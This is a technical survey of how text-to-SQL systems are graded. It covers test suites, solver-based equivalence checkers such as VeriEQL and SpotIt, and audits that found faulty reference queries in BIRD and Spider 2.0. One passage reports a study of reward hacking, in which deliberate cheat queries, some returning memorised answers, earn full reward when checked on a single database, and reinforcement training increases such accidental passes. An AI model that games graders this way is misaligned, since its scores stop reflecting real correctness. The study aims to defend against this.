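Zhong and colleagues built suites for Spider's development set, which has 1,034 questions over 20 schemas. They generated about 94 neighbours per reference and sampled 1,000 databases per schema, which took about a week on 16 processors. Spider's own databases could not distinguish 5% of the neighbours from their references. After 1,000 random databases, less than 1% remained undistinguished, and most of those were equivalent to the reference. For instance, `COUNT(*) > 1` and `COUNT(*) != 1` select the same groups, because a group always has at least one row. A few neighbours did differ from the reference, but no sampled database revealed it. One reference counts dogs younger than the average age, and changing `<` to `<=` alters the result only if a dog is exactly the average age.

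The suites contain an average of 42 databases per question but only 695 in total, because questions on the same schema share databases. Running all the reference queries on the suites took 75 minutes on one processor, compared with 1.2 minutes on the original databases.

Zhong and colleagues then graded the outputs of 21 systems that research groups had submitted to Spider. The first author received the outputs only after building the suites, so the suites could not be tailored to them. To check the verdicts, the team read 100 sampled queries that exact set match rejected and the suite accepted. All 100 were equivalent to their references, so the suite's error rate on such queries is probably below about 3%. The sample did not include queries that both metrics accepted. The suite's rejections don't need the same check, since each comes with a database on which the query and its reference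 return different results.

Taking the suite's verdicts as the truth, they calculated how often the older metrics were wrong. Each cell gives the average over the 21 systems, then the worst system, as a percentage of all questions at that difficulty:

| Difficulty | One database: false acceptances | Exact set match: false acceptances | Exact set match: false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.6 / 6.0 | 0.5 / 2.0 | 2.2 / 7.2 |
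| Medium | 5.9 / 8.2 | 0.2 / 0.7 | 1.9 / 8.0 |
| Hard | 8.0 / 10.3 | 0.5 / 4.0 | 4.4 / 12.1 |
| Extra hard | 11.0 / 17.6 | 1.7 / 5.3 | 3.2 / 8.2 |
| All | 6.5 / 9.0 | 0.5 / 2.0 | 2.6 / 8.1 |

Running queries on one database overstated accuracy by 6.5 points on average, and by up to 17.6 points on the hardest questions. Longer queries have more conditions and joins to get wrong, and a small database is less likely to expose every mistake.

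The ranking of systems changed much less. Kendall's τ measures how often two metrics put a pair of systems in the same order, and 100% means they agree on every pair. It was 98% between one database and the full suite, so the two ordered about two of the 210 pairs differently. On the extra-hard questions it fell to 82%, or about 19 pairs. For exact set match with its join bug fixed, τ was 91% overall and 75% on the hard questions. That metric scored one of the better systems 8 points too low and placed it below five weaker ones.

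These figures come from a lenient version of the test. Many systems in 2020 did not predict constants, so Zhong and colleagues tried every way of putting the reference's constants into a generated query and counted the query as correct if any resulting version passed. This can pass a query that the model got wrong. For example, a query with `LIKE '%UAL%'`, which looks for names containing "UAL", becomes correct once the reference's plain "UAL" replaces the pattern.

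### Later systems

The 21 systems predate today's language models, and the most accurate of them scored only a little above 70%. Later papers show that the gap persisted as scores rose. *CodeS* (2024), which introduced the fine-tuned models of that name, lists both scores for 16 systems on Spider's development set, and the gaps run from 4.6 to 10.6 points. Dai, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *ReEx-SQL*, give both for newer systems. A selection from the two papers:

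| System | One database | Test suite | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESDSQL-3B + NatSQL | 84.1 | 73.5 | 10.6 |
| C3 + ChatGPT | 81.8 | 71.4 | 10.4 |
| Fine-tuned SQL-PaLM | 82.8 | 78.2 | 4.6 |
| SQL-o1 + Llama3-8B | 87.4 | 79.6 | 7.8 |
| ReEx-SQL-7B | 88.8 | 83.7 | 5.1 |
| SENSE-13B | 84.1 | 83.5 | 0.6 |

SENSE-13B's small gap is probably an outlier, since the same model has a gap of 7.5 points on Spider-Realistic, a version of Spider with column names removed from the questions.

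Dai and colleagues also report a method whose measured benefit on Spider depends on the metric. Their model runs exploratory queries while it reasons. Compared with ordinary reasoning, this raised accuracy on Spider's own databases from 85.7% to 88.4%, but test-suite accuracy stayed at 83.5%, so there was no net gain when the queries were tested on other data. The method did raise test-suite accuracy by about 3 points on two harder versions of Spider.

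Ranking systems by their scores on a single database is less reliable than it was in 2020. Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, regraded the published outputs of eight Spider systems and found that, for each system, between 8.1% and 14.9% of the queries that passed on one database failed the suite. Claude had the largest share. On one database it scored 80.6%, ahead of Graphix at 79.9% and RASAT+PICARD at 76.5%, but on the suite it scored 68.6%, behind both. Rai and colleagues treat these shares as upper limits on accidental matches, because some of the failures come from ties or ambiguous references.

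*Certified Against Which Oracle?* tested four more recent models that specialise in SQL on the 508 questions of Spider-Realistic. Depending on the model, 3.35% to 11.02% of the questions received an answer that passed on the original database but failed the suite.

### Wrong queries that pass the suite

The suite covers every part of the reference, but a generated query may contain parts that the reference lacks. Suppose a model writes `status IN ('completed', 'shipped')`, which counts shipped orders as completed. The shop's table has no shipped orders. The random databases contain "completed", near variants of it and random strings, but almost certainly not "shipped", unless another question about the shop adds it. The query therefore passes the whole suite, but it returns a wrong total once the shop records a shipped order.

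Zhong and colleagues found one real case of this kind among about 200,000 outputs for WikiSQL, an older benchmark with very simple queries. The reference query selected the largest value in a column under one condition. The model's query added a second condition, that the value exceed 10. The largest value exceeded 10 in every sampled database, so both queries returned the same result.

Some references are hard to cover. Zhong and colleagues also built suites for other datasets, including ATIS, a collection of flight questions, where one reference has 24 filter conditions. A random database can test one of those conditions only if it contains a row that meets the other 23. A condition such as `COUNT(*) > 5000` is also hard to test, because only a group of exactly 5,000 rows distinguishes it from `COUNT(*) > 4999`. Zhong and colleagues estimated that their suites could reliably grade all of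 the references in Spider, 76% of those in ATIS, and 63% of those in Advising, a dataset about university courses.

Training can make such gaps matter more. Zhong and colleagues never saw a model produce a query that differed from the reference only in very unusual cases, but they warned that such queries might appear once researchers optimised for the metric. Spider's suites are public, and Dai and colleagues let their model explore the suite's databases in one experiment, but the gains were tiny.

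In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for each good output, and text-to-SQL training usually rewards a query that returns the right result on one database. Rai and colleagues tested how often wrong queries earn this reward. They wrote 2,839 deliberate cheats for made-up retail questions, such as a query that returns a memorised answer. With a single database, 54.1% of the cheats received full reward. Also checking each query on two hidden, altered copies of the database cut this to 1.9% and rejected none of 2,847 correct queries. The copies were less effective against ordinary bugs, and the share of buggy queries that received full reward fell from 29.5% to 16.8%.

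They then trained a small model with each reward. On 36 hard prompts, the share of outputs that passed on the original database but failed on a copy rose from 58.8% to 72.9% under the single-database reward. It barely changed when the reward included the copies. On ordinary prompts the share fell under both rewards, the copies did not make the model more accurate on the retail questions, and a hand check of 48 wrong outputs found no cheating. These results come from a few short runs with one small model, but they suggest that training increases accidental matches mainly when models cannot solve the questions properly.

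### Acceptable queries that fail the suite

A suite never rejects a query equivalent to the reference, but it can reject one that would be right on any data the user will ever have. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a basketball table with a column `A_wins` and the two teams' scores. A reader would expect `A_wins` to agree with `scoreA > scoreB`, but the schema doesn't require it, so the program may generate a game that team A wins with fewer points. A query that compares the scores then fails if the reference uses the column. Zhong and colleagues recommend that dataset builders also specify how to generate valid data.

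Ties cause a similar problem. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a BIRD question about the country with the smallest population. It seems reasonable for a query to return either every country with the minimum or only the first, and both queries give the same result on real populations. If a generated table contained a tie for the smallest population, the query the annotator had not chosen would be marked wrong.

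Such rejections are common. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, a language model labelled all 521 answers from the four SQL models that had passed on the original database and failed the suite:

| Reason for the rejection | Share |
|---|---|
| The question leaves the disputed point open | 37.4% |
| The query answers the question wrongly | 26.1% |
| The reference is probably at fault | 20.5% |
| The queries differ only on unrealistic data | 15.9% |

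If these labels are right, a gap of 11 points between the two metrics contains only about 3 points of real errors.

Two SQL experts then judged every distinct answer from two of the models in one run, without seeing the references or either metric's results. They considered about 36% of the answers the suite rejected to be wrong, along with 15% to 18% of those it accepted. Where the experts agreed, testing on the original database matched their judgment for 79% and 80% of the two models' answers, and testing on the suite matched it for 77% and 74%. The suite is clearly better than the original database at detecting queries that differ from the reference, but on this evidence it is no better at detecting queries that fail to answer the question.

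### Why most benchmarks still use one database

BIRD has no test suites. *CodeS* attributes this to the size of BIRD's databases, which hold so many values that two different queries seldom return the same result by chance. Li and colleagues put the average at 549,000 rows per database, while Spider's have about 2,000. Rai and colleagues' retail data support this explanation up to a point. With 50 customers, 29.2% of buggy queries passed on the original database, compared with 0.8% with 500 customers.

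But many questions concern only a small slice of the data, such as one school or one year, and a large database doesn't help if that slice has three rows. Habibollah and Rafiei (2026), in *SynSQL*, tested how much scores change when a second database is added. A language model reads the question and the schema and writes rows for the relevant tables. A model then scores the data and requests revisions, up to three times. Because the rows are based on the question and not on the reference query, they can include cases that the query's author never considered, although the reference query still supplies the expected result. With GPT-4.1-mini writing the data, five systems' scores on BIRD fell by 6.3 to 9.1 points, and four systems' scores on Spider fell by 3.1 to 5.7. Some of the queries that no longer passed were probably acceptable but failed on unrealistic rows, as happens with Zhong and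 colleagues' suites. Even so, some wrong queries seem to pass on BIRD despite its large databases.

A suite can also take up much less storage than the original database. For Academic, a dataset about research publications, Zhong and colleagues replaced a 4.81-gigabyte database with a suite of 0.03 gigabytes. BIRD's complicated references are probably a greater obstacle than size, because random data would cover them poorly, as in ATIS and Advising. Dave and colleagues also cite the need for realistic data and the computing time as drawbacks of the method.

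Spider 2.0 is hard to test on other data because doing so requires both the system's query and the reference query. XLANG Lab, which runs Spider 2.0, asks systems to submit tables of results instead of queries. It has released the expected answers for every task but only a small number of reference queries. Habibollah and Rafiei could still try a second database on 135 questions that run on SQLite, a small free database system. GPT 5.4 passed 40.0% of them on the original data and 25.9% on both the original and a second database written by Gemini 3 Flash.

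Even some versions of Spider, such as Spider-DK and Dr.Spider, had no test suites when *CodeS* appeared, so *CodeS* reports only single-database scores for them. In September 2026, *Certified Against Which Oracle?* still described a test suite of similar quality for another family of benchmarks as future work.

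## Searching for a database that separates two queries

Zhong and colleagues build their test suites from the reference query alone, so the suites can miss mistakes in parts that only the generated query has. A search that starts from both queries can target their differences. Bounded equivalence checking does this by treating the database contents as unknowns and solving for values that make the two results differ. The bound is a maximum of K rows per table. The method needs only a schema and two queries, so it also works for BIRD, which has no test suites.

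### Turning queries into constraints

*VeriEQL* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is a checker that works this way. It gives each table K symbolic rows, whose values are variables. Each row has a deletion flag, so a table can also have fewer than K rows. VeriEQL translates both queries into constraints that link these rows to the results, then adds the schema's rules, such as unique keys, and the requirement that the two results differ. It passes all these constraints to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy them or proves that none exist.

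Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SpotIt*, illustrate the method with two queries on a table R, with K = 1:

```
Q1: SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 1
Q2: SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 2
```

Let x be the id in the table's only row, and let u and v be the ids in the result rows of Q1 and Q2. Del marks a result row as absent.

```
Q1:         (x > 1 → u = x and not Del(u))  and  (x ≤ 1 → Del(u))
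Q2:         (x > 2 → v = x and not Del(v))  and  (x ≤ 2 → Del(v))
Difference: the two result rows differ
```

Both queries return nothing if x is 1 or less, and both return x if x is 3 or more. The only solution is x = 2, for which Q1 returns 2 and Q2 returns nothing. The solver derives this from the inequalities instead of trying numbers one by one.

Query A and the shop's reference query can be encoded in the same way. With K = 1 there is a single order with region r, status s and amount a. A sum always returns one row, so the results y₁ and y₂ need no deletion flag:

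```
Reference:  if r = 'North' and s = 'completed' then y₁ = a, otherwise y₁ = NULL
Query A:    if r = 'North' then y₂ = a, otherwise y₂ = NULL
Difference: y₁ ≠ y₂
```

The results can differ only if the order is in the North, its status is not "completed", and its amount is not NULL. One solution is the row (5, North, cancelled, 60), which showed earlier that query A was wrong. For query B, the constraints on y₂ are the same as those on y₁, so the solver proves that no solution exists. A query with `status IN ('completed', 'shipped')` fails because setting s to "shipped" makes the results differ.

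The first counterexample the solver finds may not be the most informative one. Query C double counts, but exposing that takes two rows in `order_items`. With K = 1, the solver instead finds a completed northern order with no items, which the join drops. The verdict on query C is right either way, but a developer who reads only this counterexample might fix the dropped order and miss the double counting.

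He and colleagues tested VeriEQL mainly on LeetCode, a programming practice website that accepts or rejects SQL answers by running them on test databases. They paired 23,994 accepted answers with correct queries they had written. VeriEQL could process only 77.1% of the pairs, but it found counterexamples for 3,586, or 14.9% of the total. When He and colleagues ran the queries on the counterexamples in MySQL, the results differed for 3,584 pairs, and a MySQL bug explained the other two.

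Without the schema's rules, VeriEQL reported 11,390 counterexamples, of which only 2,754 were genuine. The rest either broke a rule, for instance by repeating a value that must be unique, or did not make the two queries' results differ.

### What an empty search proves

If the solver proves that no solution exists, the two queries agree on every database with at most K rows per table. This covers far more databases than any test suite with tables of the same size, because the rows can hold any values the encoding allows. The proof does not cover larger tables. Suppose the shop's manager asks which regions have more than five orders, and the model writes `HAVING COUNT(*) > 6` instead of `> 5`. The two queries differ only when a region has exactly six orders. With K = 5, both always return an empty list, so the search finds no difference.

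Such mistakes seem to be uncommon. He et al. read 50 of the LeetCode pairs for which VeriEQL had found no counterexample, and all 50 were equivalent. In a small collection of pairs from earlier research papers, however, 7 of the 34 pairs without a counterexample were not equivalent. Two of the seven contain a condition such as `COUNT(F.fid) > 1000` and can be separated only by a database with more than 1,000 rows. VeriEQL raises K step by step. Within ten minutes, it reached K = 5 for 71% of the LeetCode pairs without a counterexample and K = 100 for only 3%.

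*Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) criticises trusting a search that stops at an arbitrary number of rows, K, and works out how large K has to be for some kinds of query. In its opening example, two queries list the names of VIP customers, but only one removes duplicates. Their results match on any table with one row and differ once two VIPs share a name, so K must be at least 2 for the search to find the difference.

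*Few Rows Tell Them Apart* proves that two conjunctive queries (joins and equality filters, without sums) are equivalent on databases of any size if no database with up to 2ʷ · n rows per table separates them, where n is the number of tables a query reads, counting repeats, and w is roughly the number of columns whose different values add copies of a row to the result. In the VIP example both are 1, so the bound is 2. The result extends to some queries with comparisons such as `> 100`, but it would not determine whether the shop's revenue queries are equivalent.

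The comparison rule also limits what a search can find. SpotIt follows BIRD in comparing results as sets, so it would treat the two VIP queries as equal for every K. It would also accept the faulty join that returns 100, 100 and 250.

### Ten systems on BIRD

Klopfenstein and colleagues built SpotIt by extending VeriEQL to handle the kind of SQL that text-to-SQL systems write. VeriEQL stored a date as a single integer, which is enough to compare two dates but not to extract the year from one. SpotIt uses three integers for year, month and day, with constraints that rule out impossible dates such as 30 February. It also adds string functions and SQL's automatic conversions between types. For the CSC-32B system, these additions raised the share of query pairs that SpotIt could encode from 84.8% to 94.9%.

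SpotIt then runs both queries on each counterexample in a real database engine, such as SQLite, and keeps the counterexample only if the results differ. Between 4% and 7% of the counterexamples failed this check. In one of them, two posts had NULL as their view count, and both queries selected the author of the most viewed post. SpotIt's encoding resolved the tie differently for the two queries, while SQLite returned the same author for both.

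In a final step, SpotIt takes each database that separates one system's query from the reference and runs the other systems' queries for that question on it. This can catch a wrong query that the solver couldn't encode, since running a query requires no encoding.

Klopfenstein and colleagues obtained the outputs of ten systems from BIRD's leaderboard for 1,533 development questions. They searched for counterexamples, with K = 5, only where a system's query had passed BIRD's official test. SpotIt could encode 94% to 97% of these pairs, depending on the system, and when it found a counterexample it took one to four seconds on average. The table gives the six systems with the highest official scores:

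| System | Official test | SpotIt | SpotIt with reused counterexamples | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-32B | 71.32 | 58.80 | 57.82 | 1 → 4 |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.53 | 59.84 | 59.13 | 2 → 1 |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.36 | 55.87 | 55.02 | 3 → 6 |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.23 | 59.45 | 59.00 | 4 → 2 |
| CSC-7B | 69.17 | 58.54 | 57.95 | 5 → 3 |
| RSL-SQL | 67.67 | 56.58 | 55.80 | 6 → 5 |

Across all ten systems, scores fell by 9.8 to 13.5 points without reuse and by 10.2 to 14.3 points with it. CSC-32B lost 13.5 points, because SpotIt separated 207 of its 1,094 passing queries from their references. The four lowest-ranked systems kept their places. Some of the changes in rank at the top reflect tiny differences in score, though. CSC-32B, in fourth place, is only two questions behind CSC-7B, in third.

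These scores are still upper bounds on how often a system's query is equivalent to the reference, because SpotIt counts a query as a match if it cannot encode the pair or runs out of time. A larger K might also separate a few more pairs. For CSC-32B, raising K from 1 to 2 exposed many more differences, but raising it beyond 3 exposed very few more.

The pairs that SpotIt cannot encode matter more on Spider 2.0. Klopfenstein and colleagues tested GPT-5 and OmniSQL, a fine-tuned model, on the 135 questions that run on SQLite. GPT-5's score fell from 42.2% to 36.3%, and OmniSQL's from 34.1% to 22.2%. GPT-5 had passed the official test on 57 questions, but SpotIt could encode only 29 of those pairs and separated 8. OmniSQL had passed on 46, of which SpotIt could encode 28 and separated 16. If the other pairs contain mistakes at a similar rate, both scores should have fallen much further.

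### SQL that the solver gets wrong

SpotIt has no encoding for window functions, which compute a value such as a rank or a running total across several rows, or for recursive queries, which repeatedly apply a step to their own output. Window functions appear in 52.6% of the unsupported Spider 2.0 queries. These gaps are at least visible, because SpotIt reports when it cannot process a pair of queries.

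A tool that encodes SQL incorrectly can declare two different queries equivalent, and replaying counterexamples cannot catch this mistake because there is no counterexample to replay. An and Rigger (2026), in *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation*, found that VeriEQL silently treats the filter `name = 'a'` as equivalent to `name = 'a' OR name2 = 'b'`. A row with "b" in `name2` and a name other than "a" in `name` satisfies only the second filter. VeriEQL also treats `AVG(age)` and `SUM(age)/COUNT(age)` as equivalent, which is right for MySQL but wrong for SQLite, the engine that BIRD uses. For the ages 20 and 21, MySQL returns 20.5 for both expressions, while SQLite returns 20.5 for the first and 20 for the second. An and Rigger suggest that such tools should answer "unknown" when they don't model a feature precisely.

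Their own tool, SQLWitness, runs both queries on many tiny databases in the real engine instead of using a solver. For each data type, it starts with two arbitrary values and NULL, then adds the constants from both queries and, for numbers, the values just above and below. For example, `age >= 20` adds 19, 20 and 21. It fills the tables at random from these values while respecting keys, and gradually raises the limit on rows per table, starting from one. It stops when it finds a difference, or after 19 consecutive rounds in which no condition it tracks takes a value (true, false or NULL) it hadn't taken before.

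This resembles Zhong and colleagues' method, except that SQLWitness also takes constants from the generated query. It would therefore try the status "shipped". The constants matter a lot: without them, the share of BIRD pairs that SQLWitness separated fell from 50.6% to 16.0%. (These shares include queries that had already failed BIRD's official test, so they say nothing about how many passing queries are wrong.)

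An and Rigger tested SQLWitness, VeriEQL, SpotIt and two other tools on 26,665 query pairs in four dialects of SQL. SQLWitness took 0.12 seconds per pair on average, compared with 2.28 for SpotIt, and separated more pairs than any other tool in every collection. The solver-based tools failed on at least 20% of pairs in most collections, and on at least 95% in one written for Microsoft's SQL Server. These failure rates are hard to compare with SpotIt's 94% to 97% coverage on BIRD, because An and Rigger allowed only 60 seconds per pair, counted time-outs as failures and included queries that had failed the official test.

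Random search also misses some pairs. On Spider and BIRD, SQLWitness, VeriEQL and ParSEval between them separated 1,111 pairs. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2025) is designed to generate a test database for each path through a query's execution plan. SQLWitness separated 923 of the 1,111 pairs in all ten runs, but it never separated 50 of them. Some of the 50 needed an unusual value. For example, `ORDER BY LONGITUDE` and `ORDER BY ABS(LONGITUDE)` differ only if a longitude is negative, and SQLWitness did not try negative numbers. VeriEQL separated 27 of the 50, though a few of those results depend on how the engine breaks ties. An and Rigger recommend running the fast search first and passing only the pairs it cannot separate to a solver, which seems sensible.

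### Counterexamples that would never occur

A solver can return any values that satisfy the constraints, however strange. SpotIt's counterexamples contain patients born in the year 1000 and strings such as "2147483648" in place of names. Odd values alone don't invalidate a counterexample, since realistic ones might also separate the queries. As with test suites, a counterexample is a problem when it works only because the data are impossible.

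*SpotIt+* (Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from BIRD's football database. The question asks for a team's average speed in building up play. The model's query uses `AVG(speed)`, which skips missing values, while the reference divides `SUM(speed)` by the number of all rows. SpotIt separates the two queries with a row whose speed is NULL, but BIRD's table has no such row.

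SpotIt+ tries to exclude these cases by learning rules from the benchmark's database. It records each numeric column's range, the values in columns with few distinct entries, the columns that never contain NULL, and some relationships between columns. A language model then judges whether each rule would hold beyond this database. The model kept 1,916 of 6,264 rules, which SpotIt+ passes to the solver as extra constraints.

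| | Official test | SpotIt, rerun | SpotIt+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-32B | 71.32 | 60.10 | 63.43 |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.53 | 60.89 | 63.56 |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.36 | 56.91 | 60.56 |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.23 | 60.50 | 63.17 |

The extra rules removed between a quarter and a third of the separations for each of the ten systems, and the total drops shrank to between 6.1 and 8.8 points. (In this rerun, plain SpotIt was slightly more lenient than in the original experiment.) CSC-32B ranked second instead of third or fourth, so its fall in the ranking was partly due to counterexamples that conflict with patterns in BIRD's data.

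The extra rules can also hide real mistakes. In another BIRD question, the user wants districts where the average income is above 8,000 but no more than 9,000. The reference query uses `BETWEEN 8000 AND 9000`, which wrongly includes 8,000. Incomes in BIRD's database start at 8,110, so a rule based on the observed range would exclude 8,000, the only value that exposes the mistake. The language model loosened this range, and SpotIt+ found the counterexample.

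The shop example has the same difficulty. A rule that allows only the statuses already in the shop's table would stop the search from rejecting the query that also counts shipped orders. Whether that query is acceptable depends on whether the shop will ever use the status "shipped", which the current data cannot show. The search would still reject Query A, because the rule allows a cancelled order in the North.

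### When the reference is the wrong query

A counterexample proves that two queries differ, but not which one answers the question. Klopfenstein and colleagues read a random sample of 50 CSC-32B queries that SpotIt had separated from the reference queries. The model's query was wrong in 26% of cases, and the question was ambiguous in 10%. In most of the rest, the reference query was wrong. If the sample is representative, only about a quarter of the 207 separated queries are silent errors.

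Some of the wrong queries resemble query A. One question asks for the college of a person with the first name Katy and a particular major. The model's query leaves out the major, so it returns an extra college if another Katy has a different major. One of the ambiguous questions asks for the "members" of a club who study environmental engineering. Here, "members" could mean everyone in the club or only those whose recorded position is "Member".

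The reference queries contain equally ordinary mistakes. One question asks which country's petrol station had the first paying customer on 25 August 2012, but the reference sorts the times so that the last customer comes first. Another asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein, where "-" and "+-" count as normal. The annotator wrote `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. SQLite treats the string after `OR` as false, so the condition excludes "-" but lets "+-" through. On BIRD's database, the reference and the model's query return the same birthday. SpotIt separated them with a single patient whose level is "+-". All ten systems had written queries for this question that differ from the reference.

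Such agreement among the systems was a strong sign of a faulty reference. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the official test and SpotIt separated all ten queries from the reference. Klopfenstein and colleagues checked these questions by hand and found that 31 had faulty references, 3 were ambiguous and 2 had been answered wrongly by the systems. Expert audits of BIRD's references have also found many faults.

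This makes SpotIt's ranking hard to interpret, since a system can lose points for a correct query when the reference is wrong. Alpha-SQL's score fell the most, by 14.3 points, but without a hand check of its separated queries, nobody can tell whether it makes more mistakes than the other systems or more often gives correct queries where the annotators made mistakes.

Klopfenstein and colleagues extend the argument to queries that fail the official test. On 294 questions, CSC-32B and at least eight of the other nine systems failed. If most of those reference queries are faulty too, even a perfect system could score little more than 80% on BIRD's development set. The 36 questions only weakly support this estimate, because every system returned the expected result for them on BIRD's own data. Systems can also fail the same question because it is hard, and Klopfenstein and colleagues did not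 report how many of the 294 reference queries are wrong.

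## Errors in reference queries and ambiguous questions

Under all the metrics so far, a faulty reference can cause correct queries to fail and wrong ones to pass. SpotIt's manual check found many faulty references, but it covered only a small sample of questions. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) and *Automated Validating and Fixing of Text-to-SQL Translation with Execution Consistency* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) report audits of much larger sets. Both found faults in about half of the BIRD questions they checked. Correcting the faults raised most systems' scores in the first study but lowered all of them in the second.

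### When a faulty reference raises or lowers a score

Let e be the share of questions with a faulty reference. On those questions, let r be the share of a model's answers that are right and s the share that pass. If the grading is otherwise perfect, then

reported accuracy − true accuracy = e · (s − r)

Suppose half of the questions have faulty reference queries, and on those questions a model is right 40% of the time but passes only 20% of the time. Its score is then 10 points too low. If it were right 20% of the time but passed 40% of the time, its score would be 10 points too high.

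*Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken* (2026), a shorter paper on Jin and colleagues' audit, describes four BIRD questions that need `COUNT(DISTINCT …)` but for which the annotators wrote a plain `COUNT`. The OpenSearch-SQL system made the same mistake and passed, while CHESS included the `DISTINCT` and failed.

Models can learn such mistakes from the benchmark's training questions. More than 150 of Spider's training queries use an inner join where, according to Yang and colleagues, the question needs a left join. They gave three leading systems ten similar questions, and all three made this mistake on every question until they were trained on corrected queries. In a talk also called *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks Are Broken*, Kang described a similar experiment with a small model and 164 BIRD questions. Training the model on the original reference queries instead of corrected ones lowered its accuracy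 on other questions by about 5%, and it left out `DISTINCT` just as the annotators had.

### An audit of BIRD and Spider 2.0

Jin and colleagues audited two sets of questions. BIRD Mini-Dev is an official selection of 500 questions from BIRD's development set, of which 498 are unique. Spider 2.0-Snow is a variant of Spider 2.0 with 547 questions, but its maintainers had published reference queries for only 121 of them, so the audit covers those. It had three stages:

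1. An AI reviewer called SAR-Agent, built on OpenAI's o3 model, read each question with its hint, reference query and schema. It wrote a query to check one aspect of the reference, ran it on the database, and used the result to choose the next check. After at most 30 steps it wrote a report with its reasons.
2. Two members of the team independently checked the reasons for every question that SAR-Agent had flagged. If they disagreed, all four members discussed the question.
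3. The team looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same database. For BIRD, they also added the faults from an earlier audit by the company Arcwise, whose SQL experts had listed 161 faulty Mini-Dev questions in 2024.

SAR-Agent flagged 274 questions in Mini-Dev, and the team confirmed 228 of them, including 138 of Arcwise's 161. Adding the 23 from Arcwise that SAR-Agent missed and 12 more from the third stage brings the total to 263 of 498 (52.8%). In Spider 2.0-Snow, the team confirmed 70 of 79 flagged questions and found six more, totaling 76 of 121 (62.8%). SAR-Agent cost 44 cents per question on BIRD and $1.11 on Spider 2.0-Snow.

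Jin and colleagues sorted the faults into four kinds. A question can have more than one.

| Fault | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| The query does not match the wording of the question | 77 | 37 |
| The query does not fit the data or the schema | 152 | 44 |
| The query or hint contains a mistake about the subject matter | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 |
| Questions with at least one fault | 263 of 498 | 76 of 121 |

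A Spider 2.0-Snow question asks for the weather within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a spot in the Persian Gulf. The reference query contains `ST_POINT(26.75, 51.5)`, but Snowflake's function takes the longitude first, so the query searches in northern Ukraine.

One question in BIRD is what percentage of the trading cards without a power value are available in French. The reference query has the same error as query C: it joins the cards to a table with one row per translation, then counts rows instead of distinct cards. The extended version of Jin and colleagues' paper includes SAR-Agent's checks on this reference query. Of the 31,053 cards without a power value, 14,892 (48.0%) have a French translation, but the reference query returns 13.0%.

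**Subject matter.** Another BIRD question asks which state special schools have the most students in grades 1 through 12. The hint defines this as "K-12", and the reference query sorts by K-12 enrolment. But that column also counts kindergarteners, whom the question excludes.

A third BIRD question, which asks which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix, is ambiguous. It doesn't specify whether to return the driver's name or ID number, and the database contains many races with that name. The reference query returns the ID and searches all of these races together. The database also stores lap times as text, so the query wrongly sorts them alphabetically.

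### Sixteen systems on corrected questions

To find out how much such faults matter, Jin and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's full development set and corrected the 48 that had faults. They changed 41 reference queries, 19 questions, 17 hints and one column description. They then ran 16 open-source systems from BIRD's leaderboard on the original and corrected versions.

Twelve systems scored higher on the corrected questions and four scored lower. On average, the corrections turned 16.4 failures into passes and 8.0 passes into failures, so the usual score mostly understated accuracy. CHESS gained the most, from 62% to 81%. It went from failing to passing on 12 questions where the team had corrected only the reference, and 11 of its original answers to those questions already matched the corrected reference.

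The extended paper also gives scores for a version in which people corrected only the reference queries and left the questions and hints as they were. The table shows seven of the systems and the average of all 16:

| System | Original | Fully corrected | Only references corrected | Rank, original → fully corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 62 | 81 | 80 | 7 → 1 |
| GenaSQL | 64 | 81 | 75 | 6 → 1 |
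| MAC-SQL | 58 | 75 | 70 | 14 → 5 |
| Contextual-SQL | 73 | 71 | 69 | 1 → 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71 | 69 | 71 | 2 → 11 |
| GSR | 66 | 68 | 75 | 4 → 13 |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56 | 52 | 58 | 15 → 16 |
| Average of all 16 | 62.4 | 70.5 | 70.4 | |

Jin and colleagues measured the agreement between rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking on the 100 original questions correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on BIRD's full development set, so the sample was fairly representative. But the ranking on the original questions correlated at only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected versions of those questions.

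After the team corrected the references, wrong queries for six questions still returned the same result as the reference, so the team also changed the data. In the Grand Prix question, they added a lap of 11 minutes, which an alphabetical sort ranks as shorter than a lap of 1 or 2 minutes. Without the data changes, the 16 systems would have averaged 71.8% instead of 70.5%, and two of them would have scored 3 points higher. The original data therefore made the benchmark slightly too lenient, although errors in its references had made it too harsh.

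### How much depends on the auditors' choices

Jin and colleagues count an ambiguous question as faulty even if the reference query is a reasonable answer to it. At most 78 of the 263 faulty Mini-Dev questions have ambiguity as their only fault, so at least 185 of the 498 questions in Mini-Dev (37%) have a fault other than ambiguity. The same calculation for Spider 2.0-Snow gives at least 58 of 121 questions (48%).

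Some of the other faults are also debatable. Several BIRD hints define a patient's age as the current year minus the year of birth. The audit counts this as a mistake because the result can be a year too high before the patient's birthday. This definition is crude, but a model that uses it is following the benchmark's instructions.

The human checkers also read SAR-Agent's reasons before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree. However, they did not systematically review the questions that SAR-Agent had passed, so they may have missed some faults.

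Rewriting the questions may have made the task easier, but this doesn't seem to be the main reason scores rose. When only the references were corrected, the average score was almost the same as with full corrections. Thirteen of the 16 systems still scored higher than with no corrections, and CHESS still came first.

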